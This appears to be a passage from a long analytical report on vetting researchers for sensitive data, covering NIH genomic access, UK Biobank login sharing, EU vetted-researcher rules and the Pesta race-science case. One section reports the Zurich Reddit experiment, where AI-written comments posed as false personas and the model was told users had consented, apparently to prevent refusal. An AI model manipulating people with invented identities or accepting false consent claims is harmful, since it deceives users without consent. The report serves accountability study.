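McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, describes such a case at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has collected brain scans and DNA from more than 11,000 American children. NIH bars people in countries it regards as adversaries from accessing the data. A former NIH official and Terry Jernigan, the study's national co-director, said the researcher got around the ban by faking an affiliation with an American university.

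NIH's rules should have made this hard, because applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists and their institutions have to authorise the request. Either the authorisation was false as well or nobody confirmed it with the university, and NIH has not explained which. It told McIntire that it had "made enhancements that will prevent this type of incident", but outsiders can't judge that claim without knowing what the enhancements are. Calling the university on a number the applicant didn't supply would probably expose most invented posts.

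The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested a similar check on buyers of radioactive materials. American businesses need a licence to buy certain of these materials, which have industrial uses but could go into a "dirty bomb". In 2007 the GAO reported that it had applied for licences in the names of companies that existed only on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, issued a licence within 28 days. A state regulator that received another application said it would inspect the premises first, and the GAO withdrew the application. After learning of the test, the commission temporarily suspended its licensing and changed its guidance so that staff would visit or meet applicants they did not know.

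The GAO used three more fictitious companies in a second round, published in 2016. Regulators' checks, which by then included visits to the premises, stopped two. The third obtained a licence, and sellers agreed to supply it with a dangerous quantity of material. The GAO recommended requiring sellers to confirm with the regulator that a buyer's licence is valid.

Five applications are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and a company seeking industrial materials is not much like a scientist seeking genomes. The tests are still better evidence than most records of misuse, because the GAO knew from the start which applicants were fake. A health database could test itself at little cost by submitting applications from a few invented researchers each year and counting how many it approves.

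The results also suggest that inspections are worth paying for as an identity check. The regulator that relied on paperwork approved a company that did not exist, while the prospect of an inspection ended the other application in 2007. But an inspection can also miss a fake applicant, and it proves only that the applicant is real.

### What stronger authentication would fix

Stronger logins are an obvious response to the UK Biobank case, and UK Biobank did introduce multi-factor authentication after its platform contractor raised alerts about suspicious activity. This requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. UK Biobank's committee gives no date for the change, so it is unclear whether the two borrowed accounts had this protection.

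The table below compares an identity check at entry with a second proof at login for the main ways the wrong person can get data or the right person can misuse it.

| What happens | Identity check at entry | Second proof at each login |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant invents a name or a post | Can catch it | No help, since the impostor registers their own phone |
| Someone uses a colleague's password without permission | No help | Usually blocks it |
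| A researcher lends a login to a colleague | No help | Makes lending less convenient |
| A researcher logs in and gives files to someone else | No help | No help |
| An approved researcher misuses the data personally | No help | No help, though it strengthens the evidence afterwards |

Multi-factor authentication is good at stopping impersonation. If the postgraduate or the temporary employee had only a colleague's password, taken without permission, a code sent to the colleague's phone would probably have blocked the login and alerted the colleague.

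Multi-factor authentication does much less to stop researchers from willingly sharing their accounts, because they can read out a code or hand over a hardware key. Single sign-on may make them more reluctant to share, because the login that opens the database also opens their email and perhaps their payslips. It also lets an employer close the account when someone leaves. Even so, a researcher can always log in and let somebody else use the computer.

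Researchers may willingly share their logins often enough to worry about. Many of the listings on Xianyu offered to analyse UK Biobank data for researchers who already had access, or to help people apply. Some of these services may be legitimate, and institutions have to declare any outside business that processes the data for them. But a researcher who pays a stranger to do an analysis would be tempted to hand over the login, and both would want to keep quiet about it.

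An approved user can share data without sharing an account. McIntire reports that in a separate NIH case, an approved professor analysed children's data with a graduate student on a computer in the professor's home. The student was too junior to apply for access under NIH's rules. A login check could not have detected the student, because the professor was the approved user.

A holder can also discourage account borrowing by registering new team members quickly. UK Biobank's support staff normally receive about 750 queries a week, of which roughly 260 (35%) concern applications and registration. That suggests the process takes some effort, though it doesn't show that anyone borrows an account to avoid it. If a student can get a login in a day, a colleague has less reason to lend one, and the student's activity appears under the right name. However, the holder then has more accounts to check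 and monitor.

UK Biobank's plans for reopening its platform deal only partly with this problem. It will readmit researchers and institutions whose training, annual reports and deletion of old data are all up to date, according to *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice to researchers. None of those conditions tests who is using an account. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reports in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that UK Biobank will also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, and will monitor more actively for violations. An identity review could remove accounts whose owners have left or never existed, but it would not have flagged the two borrowed accounts, which the hospitals say belonged to real, registered researchers.

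The changes have no track record yet. In December 2026 the platform was still reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), and UK Biobank had said it aimed to take new applications again late in the year.

Drawing on the listings, Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that review before access should continue, but that data holders also need oversight afterwards, with technical measures such as audit logs tied to institutions' responsibility for where the data end up. The borrowed accounts support this argument. UK Biobank can't see who is using an account at a distant hospital, but the head of the research team often can, and will probably check more carefully if the whole hospital could lose its access.

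The last row of the table, where the real account holder misuses the data, may well be the largest category. The 444 hospital employees who opened the records of patients they were not treating did not need anyone else's login. Authentication could not have stopped them, but it lets a hospital send a warning to the right person.

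## Affiliation: university posts and access to platform data

A login check can confirm that the approved researcher is the one using the account, but it gives no reason to think that the researcher will follow the rules. Many data holders look to the researcher's employer for that reassurance. UK Biobank admits only people from recognised research organisations, and NIH makes an institution authorise each request. Holders rarely spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

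1. Universities and research institutes choose trustworthy people.
2. They supervise the people they choose.
3. Their reputation suffers if one of those people misuses data, so they have a reason to choose and supervise carefully.
4. A researcher with a university post is therefore less likely to misuse access than someone without one.

Holders that turn away everyone without a university post can't check this conclusion, because it compares people with and without posts. Even if it is true, requiring a post may prevent little misuse when most applicants already have one. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 9,000 with university posts and 1,000 without, and 0.2% of those with posts and 1% of those without would misuse their access. Requiring a post keeps out 10 misusers and 990 honest people, and lets in 18 misusers. Affiliation is a good predictor in this example, since people without a post are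 five times as likely to misuse the data, but almost two-thirds of the misusers still get access.

Several public disputes over online platforms have involved people affiliated with universities. These cases show how each step of the argument can fail. They became famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often researchers with university posts misbehave.

### A Cambridge post and a private company

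Aleksandr Kogan was a University of Cambridge academic whose Facebook quiz app gathered profile information from 30 million users, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’* (2018). Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, through a commercial arrangement outside the university. In his *Written evidence* to Parliament, Kogan describes registering a company with a Cambridge colleague and signing an agreement in June 2014 with SCL Elections, an affiliate of the consultancy. Varsity's *Cambridge calls on Facebook to hand over information about academic’s role* reports Facebook's claim that the app's description presented it as Cambridge research and that Kogan never reported the change of purpose. The University of Cambridge (2018) says it lets academics have outside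 businesses if there is no conflict of interest, and that Kogan, when asked, assured it he had not used university resources or his academic data for the company. Kogan's post correctly showed that he was a working academic, but not whom he was collecting the data for. He did not need the post to get access, because Facebook at that time let outside developers in general build such apps.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

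Relying on affiliation also assumes that universities supervise research. A covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit is a better test of that assumption, because a University of Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or*, and posted 1,783 comments. Forum users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the AI comments earned 137, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

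The team used ordinary accounts that anyone can open. Reddit neither vetted the researchers nor gave them privileged access. The case can therefore test how well a university affiliation and an ethics review predict researchers' behavior, but not whether vetting by a data holder works.

Some of the comments falsely claimed to be from a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team also had an AI model read people's posting histories and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that another model could tailor its arguments to them. These users had not given informed consent, but the team told the model in its instructions that they had, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The team may have included the line to keep the model from refusing.

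The ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as part of a group of four studies, of which it was the only one to use AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Change My View bans undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not run this experiment without breaking its rules. The committee had therefore identified the main problem in advance, but its opinions were not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead.

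The researchers also changed the design after the review. According to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. Yet when the team finally told the moderators about the study, it cited the university's ethics approval and gave the reference number. If the university is right, a data holder that had confirmed the lead researcher's affiliation in April would have had outdated information by November.

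The moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They filed a complaint asking the university to apologize, review how the committee had approved the study, and advise against publication. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", said it broke the site's user agreement, and announced formal legal demands.

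The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Some deception is common in research on misinformation. But in an article cited by Swissinfo, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who do such research, accept that people should at least know they are taking part in a study. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, says researchers must tell participants about the risks even when they are low.

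### What a university's reputation does

The university's response changed after the dispute became public. Replying to the moderators' complaint, the ethics committee said it had formally warned the principal investigator and would scrutinise such studies more strictly. It also defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. In late April 2025, the moderators told the forum's users what had happened. Within days, the university announced a detailed investigation and the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised and promised to stop using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

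This supports the idea that reputation matters, since publicity seems to have achieved what a private complaint had not. But reputation matters most after an incident has become public, and it can give a university a reason to disown the researcher. Zurich said that the researchers were responsible for the project, which is hard to reconcile with its committee's warning to the principal investigator, unless the principal investigator was not the lead researcher who had left. Cambridge stressed that Kogan's company was separate, and a critic accused the university of failing to meet its own ethics code. The separation may have been incomplete. A letter from the British privacy regulator, ICO (2020), reported evidence that someone had shared data with staff at Cambridge and the University of Toronto, although the regulator could not always tell whether the data came from Kogan's app.

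A data holder that relies on a university to supervise a project could therefore learn, after a breach, that the university never considered the project its own. It is harder for the university to claim this if it signed a data use agreement than if the data holder only confirmed the researcher's job title.

### Employees of the platform

An employee's tie to a platform is much closer than a visiting academic's. The platform interviews its staff, pays them, controls the computers they use and can dismiss them. If a close institutional tie were enough to prevent misuse, employees would rarely misuse data.

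Ahmad Abouammo was Twitter's media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. In August 2022 a US jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia and of other offences. Trial evidence showed that he had taken bribes to look up Twitter users' private information and pass it to Saudi officials. The jury found him guilty on six counts and acquitted him on five (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Former Twitter worker convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia*). He was sentenced to 42 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*).

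US prosecutors also charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah. He is wanted in the United States and is presumably in Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, according to The National Interest's *Twitter Employee Busted for Spying on Dissidents for Saudi Arabia*. The charges against him remain allegations. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to the US complaint, the scheme involved access to data from more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 whose data Saudi law enforcement had asked Twitter to disclose.

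Twitter made Abouammo responsible for protecting user information, and company policy required him to report security violations and any gifts from people with business dealings with Twitter, according to *Former Twitter employee found guilty of acting as an agent* (2022). But this policy relied on employees to report themselves, which a dishonest employee was unlikely to do.

The case gives no useful estimate of how academics behave, because two employees are a tiny share of a company with thousands, and many employees can see far more than any visiting researcher. It does show that having a salary and a manager may not stop someone from taking a bribe. A government that wants data also has good reason to approach people who already have access, long after any check at hiring.

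Employees can misuse data out of loyalty to their employer, and supervision offers little protection when they believe they are doing what the company wants. In December 2022 ByteDance, then TikTok's parent company, admitted that employees had obtained data about journalists while trying to find out who was leaking company information.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University was partly about whether any misuse had occurred. The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its own tools for studying adverts.

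Facebook called the project unauthorised scraping (automated copying from its site) and alleged that the extension collected information about people who had never installed it. It also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their adverts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. A senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

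Facebook had some reason to be cautious, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had also begun with an academic collecting data through volunteers. But it had an interest in stopping research that criticised how it disclosed political adverts. Facebook had a case for calling the research misuse if that means any use outside its terms, which banned automated collection without permission, but a much weaker one if misuse has to harm somebody.

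The researchers' university posts did not settle either question. A platform's own count of academic misuse would not be very informative either, since it might include Edelson and McCoy along with Kogan.

### What EU law requires of vetted researchers

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a national regulator rather than the platform decides who can access non-public data. If the regulator finds that an applicant qualifies as a "vetted researcher" under Article 40, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The Irish regulator makes the final decision for most of the large platforms.

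Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026. Reddit's inclusion would not have brought the Zurich experiment under the new rules, because Article 40 provides access to data and the Zurich team needed only accounts to post from.

Researchers must meet seven conditions, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces from the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the evidence regulators should look for.

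| Condition | What it concerns | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Affiliation | Confirmation, such as an employment contract |
| Is independent from commercial interests | Outside ties | A declaration |
| Discloses the project's funding | Outside ties | Details such as the funder, amount and duration |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Data security | A description of risks and safeguards, perhaps with a letter from the institution |
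| Needs the data requested, for the time requested | Purpose | An explanation of why the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Will study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Purpose | A description of the research |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Publication | A commitment |

Only one of the seven conditions is strictly about affiliation. Those on commercial interests and funding address a weakness in affiliation, since an employment contract does not show who else the researcher works for. Kogan would have had to declare his company or lie about it. A lie might well have succeeded, since a declaration is no harder to give than the assurances he gave Cambridge, but it would have given the regulator clear grounds to end his access. Article 40 requires regulators to end access if they find, after an investigation, that a researcher no longer meets the conditions.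 That also covers someone who leaves the university halfway through a project, if the regulator hears about it.

The security condition affects what a researcher can do more directly. The regulator chooses how the platform must provide the data, and may allow the platform to send them to the researcher or require a secure research environment. Regardless of who employs the researchers, the operator of such an environment must give each one a unique login, limit them to the data in the approved request, keep logs that identify who had access, and minimise unauthorised copying.

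A university post is not enough to pass vetting. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how regulators rejected their application, which failed five of the seven conditions, including independence and security. The rejection shows that the regulators are strict, but not that they prevented any misuse, because an honest academic can also write an inadequate security plan.

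While the EU was working out the rules, platforms argued that researchers would handle the data negligently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, and notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

Article 40's first year provides no evidence on whether the platforms were right, because no researcher had access that could be misused. The application process opened in October 2025. According to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. That month the Commission was still meeting platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September,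 according to Bruns, regulators had still not approved any applications.

A separate rule in Article 40 covers data already public on a platform, such as open posts, and may eventually provide better evidence. Researchers who use it must meet the conditions on commercial interests, funding, security and necessity, but they don't have to belong to a research organisation, so staff of non-profit groups can also qualify. The rule has applied since 2023. So far the Commission has found that X, formerly Twitter, obstructed researchers by wrongly restricting who was eligible, and has confirmed that platforms may not refuse access because of a researcher's affiliation, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

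People with and without university jobs can therefore use the same data under the same rules. If platforms reported the number of people in each group and the breaches they committed, regulators could check whether affiliation predicts conduct. The groups would probably also differ in their projects and technical support, and public posts are less tempting to misuse than private records, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a handful of scandals.

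## Stated purpose: genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health

A university post doesn't show what a researcher wants the data for. Since 2007, NIH has reviewed the purpose of each project that uses its restricted genomic data, and it has published a list of the violations it found in roughly the first eleven years.

### From application to renewal

Most requests go through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds participants' DNA data along with information about their health and traits. As with the ABCD data, only professors and senior researchers can apply. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* still allows students and postdocs to work on a project that an eligible researcher oversees.

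The applicant chooses the datasets and describes the project in a research use statement of one or two paragraphs. The request then goes to the university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. By signing, the official vouches that the applicant is in good standing and that the project complies with the law and the university's policies. Collaborators at other universities must file their own requests with the same title and statement.

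Next, an NIH data access committee compares the project with the dataset's data use limitations. The institution that collected the data bases these limitations on what participants agreed to. Some participants, for example, allowed only research on a particular disease, or only non-profit research. The committee may ask questions if the aims are unclear or the research might stigmatise a group. It can approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision.

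The researcher and the university must also accept a data use agreement, which NIH calls a Data Use Certification. It lets them use the data only for the approved project and forbids them from identifying participants or sharing the data with anyone outside the project. They must report any violation within 24 hours. NIH posts the researcher's name and research use statement online.

Access lasts one year. To renew it, the researcher must report how they used the data and what they published. Otherwise they must close the project and destroy the data, apart from any encrypted copies the institution has to retain.

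### What a committee can learn from two paragraphs

Reviewers can use a research use statement to identify a project that conflicts with participants' consent, such as a company's study of data reserved for non-profit research. But as with any purpose review, they can't detect a later change of plan or a lie that fits the data requested. For example, DNA and cognitive test scores from the same children are equally suited to a study of sex differences and a study of race and intelligence.

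Because NIH makes the statement public, other scientists can also compare it with what the researcher publishes.

### How Bryan Pesta got the data

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio, was working with the graduate student John Fuerst and two writers on race and intelligence, Emil Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker. His collaborators were not eligible for NIH's restricted data, but Pesta could apply for it because of his university post. McIntire reports that British authorities have also kept Kirkegaard out of a national genetic database because he was not a "bona fide" researcher.

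Pesta first applied for data on about 9,500 children from a study in Philadelphia. The group expected NIH to refuse a request to study race and intelligence, and in March 2018 Fuerst wrote to Pesta that a focus on gender would be "a sneaky way" to get data for such a study. In his request the following month, Pesta proposed to study whether the sexes differ in cognitive ability. In another email, Kirkegaard suggested they "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms" to get further datasets.

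Pesta made two more requests for the Philadelphia data that year, according to Judge White in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, a federal appeals court opinion of November 2025. In July he proposed to test whether ancestry predicts mental health. In September he proposed to compare ways of building polygenic scores, which combine many genetic variants to predict a trait. The traits were schizophrenia and "educational attainment / intelligence", and he planned to analyze white and African American samples separately.

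Eight days before the September request, Pesta had asked his university for a paid sabbatical to study why some groups are smarter than others and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. The university granted it, and already had this frank description of his research on file when it endorsed a much vaguer one for NIH. Different offices probably handled the two requests, and nobody seems to have compared them.

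In August 2019 the four men published *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*, which used the Philadelphia data to argue that genes may partly explain the difference in intelligence test scores between African Americans and European Americans. Other scientists criticised them for discounting non-genetic explanations. The dataset included parents' education, for example, but not their income.

The paper revealed that Pesta's research did not match his applications. Within weeks, scientists including the geneticist Kevin Bird complained to the university and NIH. On 19 September 2019 NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data and explain himself. But it renewed one of his projects after he applied that December. About a year after the order, with the investigation still open, it also approved his request for data from the ABCD Study. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked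 why.

The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* says that he gave misleading information in that application too. The emails and court findings about his applications mostly concern the Philadelphia data, so there is less public evidence about how he misled NIH the second time.

Pesta lost his access in 2021, before he had published anything from the ABCD data, but his collaborators continued to use the data. Cleveland State concluded that Fuerst had kept an unauthorised copy, according to Bird and Carlson in *Typological thinking in human genomics research contributes to the production and prominence*. Bird and Carlson found at least eight papers and preprints in which Fuerst analysed ABCD data, written with at least five co-authors. They searched the archive's approved agreements and found none for Fuerst or any of those co-authors.

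McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the group, including one that ranked ethnic groups by IQ from samples as small as 17 children. The ABCD investigators heard about the claims from a researcher who had seen them on social media.

### What NIH and the university did

NIH issued its findings on 27 May 2021, 20 months after it ordered Pesta to stop. It found that he had:

- studied intelligence under a project he had described as research on mental health;
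- uploaded participants' genetic data, without permission, to a Dutch web service that predicts skin, hair and eye colour;
- failed to report *Global Ancestry* when he renewed a project the day before publication, although the journal had already accepted it.

NIH barred Fuerst from its restricted data for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given a researcher. It rejected his appeal that August, adding that he apparently still had Philadelphia data and had refused to destroy them.

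A university committee then found four instances of misconduct, including using the data without authorisation and failing to disclose money from a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst had started. Another committee, which included union officials, unanimously supported dismissing Pesta, and the university dismissed him in February 2022. He sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his paper. He lost in the district court and on appeal, and in 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

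Pesta denies misleading NIH. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Kelly (2026), points out that the three approvals overlapped in time and argues that the September request covered racial differences in intelligence. In Kelly's view, NIH punished Pesta under one project for work it had approved under another. The university's research integrity officer seemed to accept part of this argument in testimony.

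Kelly also notes that NIH and the university kept renewing Pesta's access after the complaints, and that nobody else at the university faced discipline. Pesta calls the upload an oversight and says NIH had let other researchers use the same service.

The argument about the September request has some merit, because anyone who read the request closely would have seen that it involved intelligence and race. But White found that the request proposed comparing methods, whereas the paper drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. Pesta told NIH in September 2019 that he had not yet written anything on the methods.

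The "sneaky way" email is the best evidence that the group planned the deception from the start. It emerged only through Pesta's lawsuit, after NIH had ruled. Until then, NIH could see that the research didn't match the application, but an honest change of plan could also have explained the mismatch.

### Sorting the 38 published violations

Pesta's case shows that a purpose review can fail, but not how often. By July 2018, before *Global Ancestry* appeared, NIH had confirmed 38 violations, equal to about 0.1% of the 42,292 requests it had approved. NIH's published summaries give enough detail to sort the 38 by cause.

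| Cause | Cases | Could a better entry check have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the researchers who submitted the data | 6 | No |
| NIH error in labelling or processing data | 5 | No |
| Software fault | 4 | No |
| Mistake by an access committee | 4 | Yes, with more careful review |
| Off-purpose use | 7 | Only if the applicant already had the plan and the committee could detect it |
| Careless handling or sharing by an approved researcher | 6 | Not by reviewing purposes, though training might help |
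| Weak security at an institution | 1 | Perhaps, by inspecting its computers |
| Breach of a publication embargo | 5 | Not by reviewing purposes |

Half of the cases (19) were errors by NIH, its software or the people who supplied the data. In one, a software bug recorded a committee's refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

Embargoes gave the original investigators time to publish first, and NIH accepts that breaching one does not affect participants' protection. In one of the five embargo cases, the original investigator had mistakenly set the embargo to zero months. So approved researchers and their trainees broke the rules in about 17 of the 38 cases, or 0.04% of approved requests.

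Better review of applications could have stopped at most 11 of the 38: the four committee mistakes and the seven cases of off-purpose use. The true number is probably lower. Two of the committee mistakes involved missing checks or paperwork, and NIH doesn't report that anyone misused the data as a result. One of the seven off-purpose users recognised and reported the error, and another had expanded a project before the committee approved the expansion. In both cases, the plan may well have changed after the researcher got access.

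The list leaves out undetected violations and every project that a committee turned away, so it can't show how much misuse the reviews prevented.

### Why 38 and 63 are not comparable

In January 2026 McIntire reported in The New York Times at least 63 incidents since 2007. This total can't be compared directly with NIH's count of 38, which covered dbGaP cases up to July 2018 and included embargo breaches. McIntire drew on records from NIH's 28 genomic repositories, included later years, and counted only improper releases, unapproved uses and data left open to theft.

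GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) suggests how the two totals fit together. GAO lists 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO does not consider a data management or security violation. Adding the other 30 to the 33 that remain from the earlier 38 after removing the five embargo breaches gives 63. McIntire probably reached the total this way, though he doesn't show the sum.

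If so, NIH confirmed about three such incidents a year before July 2018 and about five a year afterwards. The increase may not mean that researchers behaved worse, because NIH was also approving more requests and may have become better at finding violations.

Dividing 63 by the 92,000 requests that NIH has approved since 2007 gives 0.07%, which is lower than 0.1% mostly because it leaves out the embargo breaches. The number of requests is also uncertain. GAO's figures imply about 37,000 approvals in the 2023 fiscal year alone, which is hard to reconcile with 92,000 in more than 18 years. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a request. For example, one may include renewals or individual datasets as separate requests.

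Neither total is a good measure of harm. Pesta's violations may account for only one or a few of the 63 incidents, although his collaborators used the data in their research for years.

### What the refusals show

GAO reports that researchers made about 47,200 requests for NIH's restricted data in the 2023 fiscal year and that the committees approved around 78% of them. The number of requests without approval, roughly 10,000, is not a count of misuse prevented.

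NIH refuses many applications for mundane reasons. Its list of the most common ones includes an inadequate letter from an ethics board, failure to name an IT director, and an official's use of a personal email address. Applicants can correct these problems and apply again.

Another common reason for refusal is that the research use statement conflicts with the data use limitations. These refusals probably prevent some uses of people's data that those people had not allowed. But the refused applicants had described their plans openly. Purpose review therefore probably works best on honest applicants who have misunderstood the limits, and worst on people like Pesta's collaborators, who knew what NIH would refuse and planned around it.

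### Tighter entry rules

In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH officials told GAO that a few requests had raised doubts about who the applicants were, and that reviewing more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries took too much work. None of the 40 violations on GAO's list involved these countries. However, the researcher who faked an American affiliation that year was in China, and the ban can't stop applicants who lie about where they are.

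NIH has also changed its data use agreement. Since January 2025 the university has had to certify that the research use statement is "truthful and accurate". The new version lets NIH reject or end a project with significant potential to harm participants or the groups they belong to. Researchers who become aware of such potential must tell NIH within 24 hours.

The ABCD data now have their own platform. Applicants must come from an accredited institution, take a course on responsible use and pass a test. They must also have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct.

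These rules probably would not have stopped Pesta. He belonged to a university, and a course would not have deterred a group that was hiding its purpose. The university might have signed the new certification without checking it, since nobody seems to have compared his earlier requests with his sabbatical plans. The rule against previous misuse is the most relevant, but NIH approved his ABCD request before it had found him guilty of anything. Suspending new approvals during an investigation would have stopped that request, but it would also delay researchers who turn out to be innocent.

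More data may soon come under this kind of review. In December 2025, NIH proposed common rules for deciding which research data need controlled access, and took comments until March 2026 (NIH, 2025). Some researchers want fewer restrictions. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, Susan Tapert, an ABCD investigator, supports protecting participants but objects that NIH's computer-security requirements are already too burdensome for de-identified data.

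### Censorship and consent

Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, criticised NIH in a 2024 law review article for discouraging research that might stigmatise groups. McIntire reports that Candeub compared this to the persecution of Galileo.

Kelly makes a similar complaint about Cleveland State. He quotes messages in which members of the misconduct committee called Pesta's research harmful and discussed saying so in their report. White replies that the committee left much of this language out of the report, and that no reasonable jury could conclude that the paper's content motivated the investigation or the dismissal.

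The censorship objection applies more strongly to the review of applications than to Pesta's punishment. Officials can disagree about what stigmatises a group, and the official definition can change with the government. Within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large genetic database.

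Refusing applications on unpopular subjects also rewards dishonesty. A researcher who openly proposes to study race and intelligence may be denied data that another gets by claiming to study sex differences. Enforcement can also be uneven, because other scientists will probably check a paper that angers them more carefully than a dull one that strayed just as far from its application.

Participants' consent is a better justification for reviewing purposes, because a committee that enforces only the limits participants set doesn't have to decide which conclusions are acceptable. Bird and Carlson argue that people joined these studies on the understanding that the results would serve medical research. If NIH refuses a request, the applicant can still study and publish on race and intelligence, but not with DNA that families gave for another purpose. Several ABCD families told McIntire that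 they would never have taken part if they had known about this use.

Consent doesn't justify every refusal, though. Some datasets are open to general research use, which might include a study of race and intelligence. NIH would then have to base any refusal on possible harm to a group, which brings back the disagreement about what counts as harm.

Participants also can't object to a use they don't know about. The ABCD investigators decided not to tell families about the misuse, because they feared causing distress and drawing attention to the papers. McIntire told some of the families himself.

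## Character: background checks in security programmes

Governments often investigate the character of people who seek access to military secrets or dangerous pathogens, whereas NIH's committees judge the project and largely trust the applicant to be honest. Government investigators look up old debts and arrests, ask references about the applicant's drinking, and sometimes use a polygraph. These programmes have screened millions of people, so they are the best place to look for evidence that character checks can predict betrayal.

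### What investigators look for

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists the 13 guidelines that American officials applied at the time. Four concerned loyalty and outside ties: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. The others covered money, alcohol, drugs, crime, mental health, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, earlier security violations and misuse of computers. Officials reinvestigated people with top secret clearances at least every five years, and others every 10 or 15 years.

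A personnel reliability programme goes further. The US government first developed these programmes for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. They can include psychological evaluations, medical examinations, random drug tests and credit checks, and they usually require staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

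Most scientists who handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, face a simpler check. The FBI checks their names and fingerprints against federal databases for specific grounds for disqualification, such as a serious conviction, current illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution or suspected terrorist links.

All these checks assume that people who have broken rules before will break them again, and that people under strain are easier to tempt. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how the two might combine, with a personal problem building up over months until a small event, such as another lawyer's bill in an expensive divorce, makes espionage look like the only solution.

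### What American spies had in common

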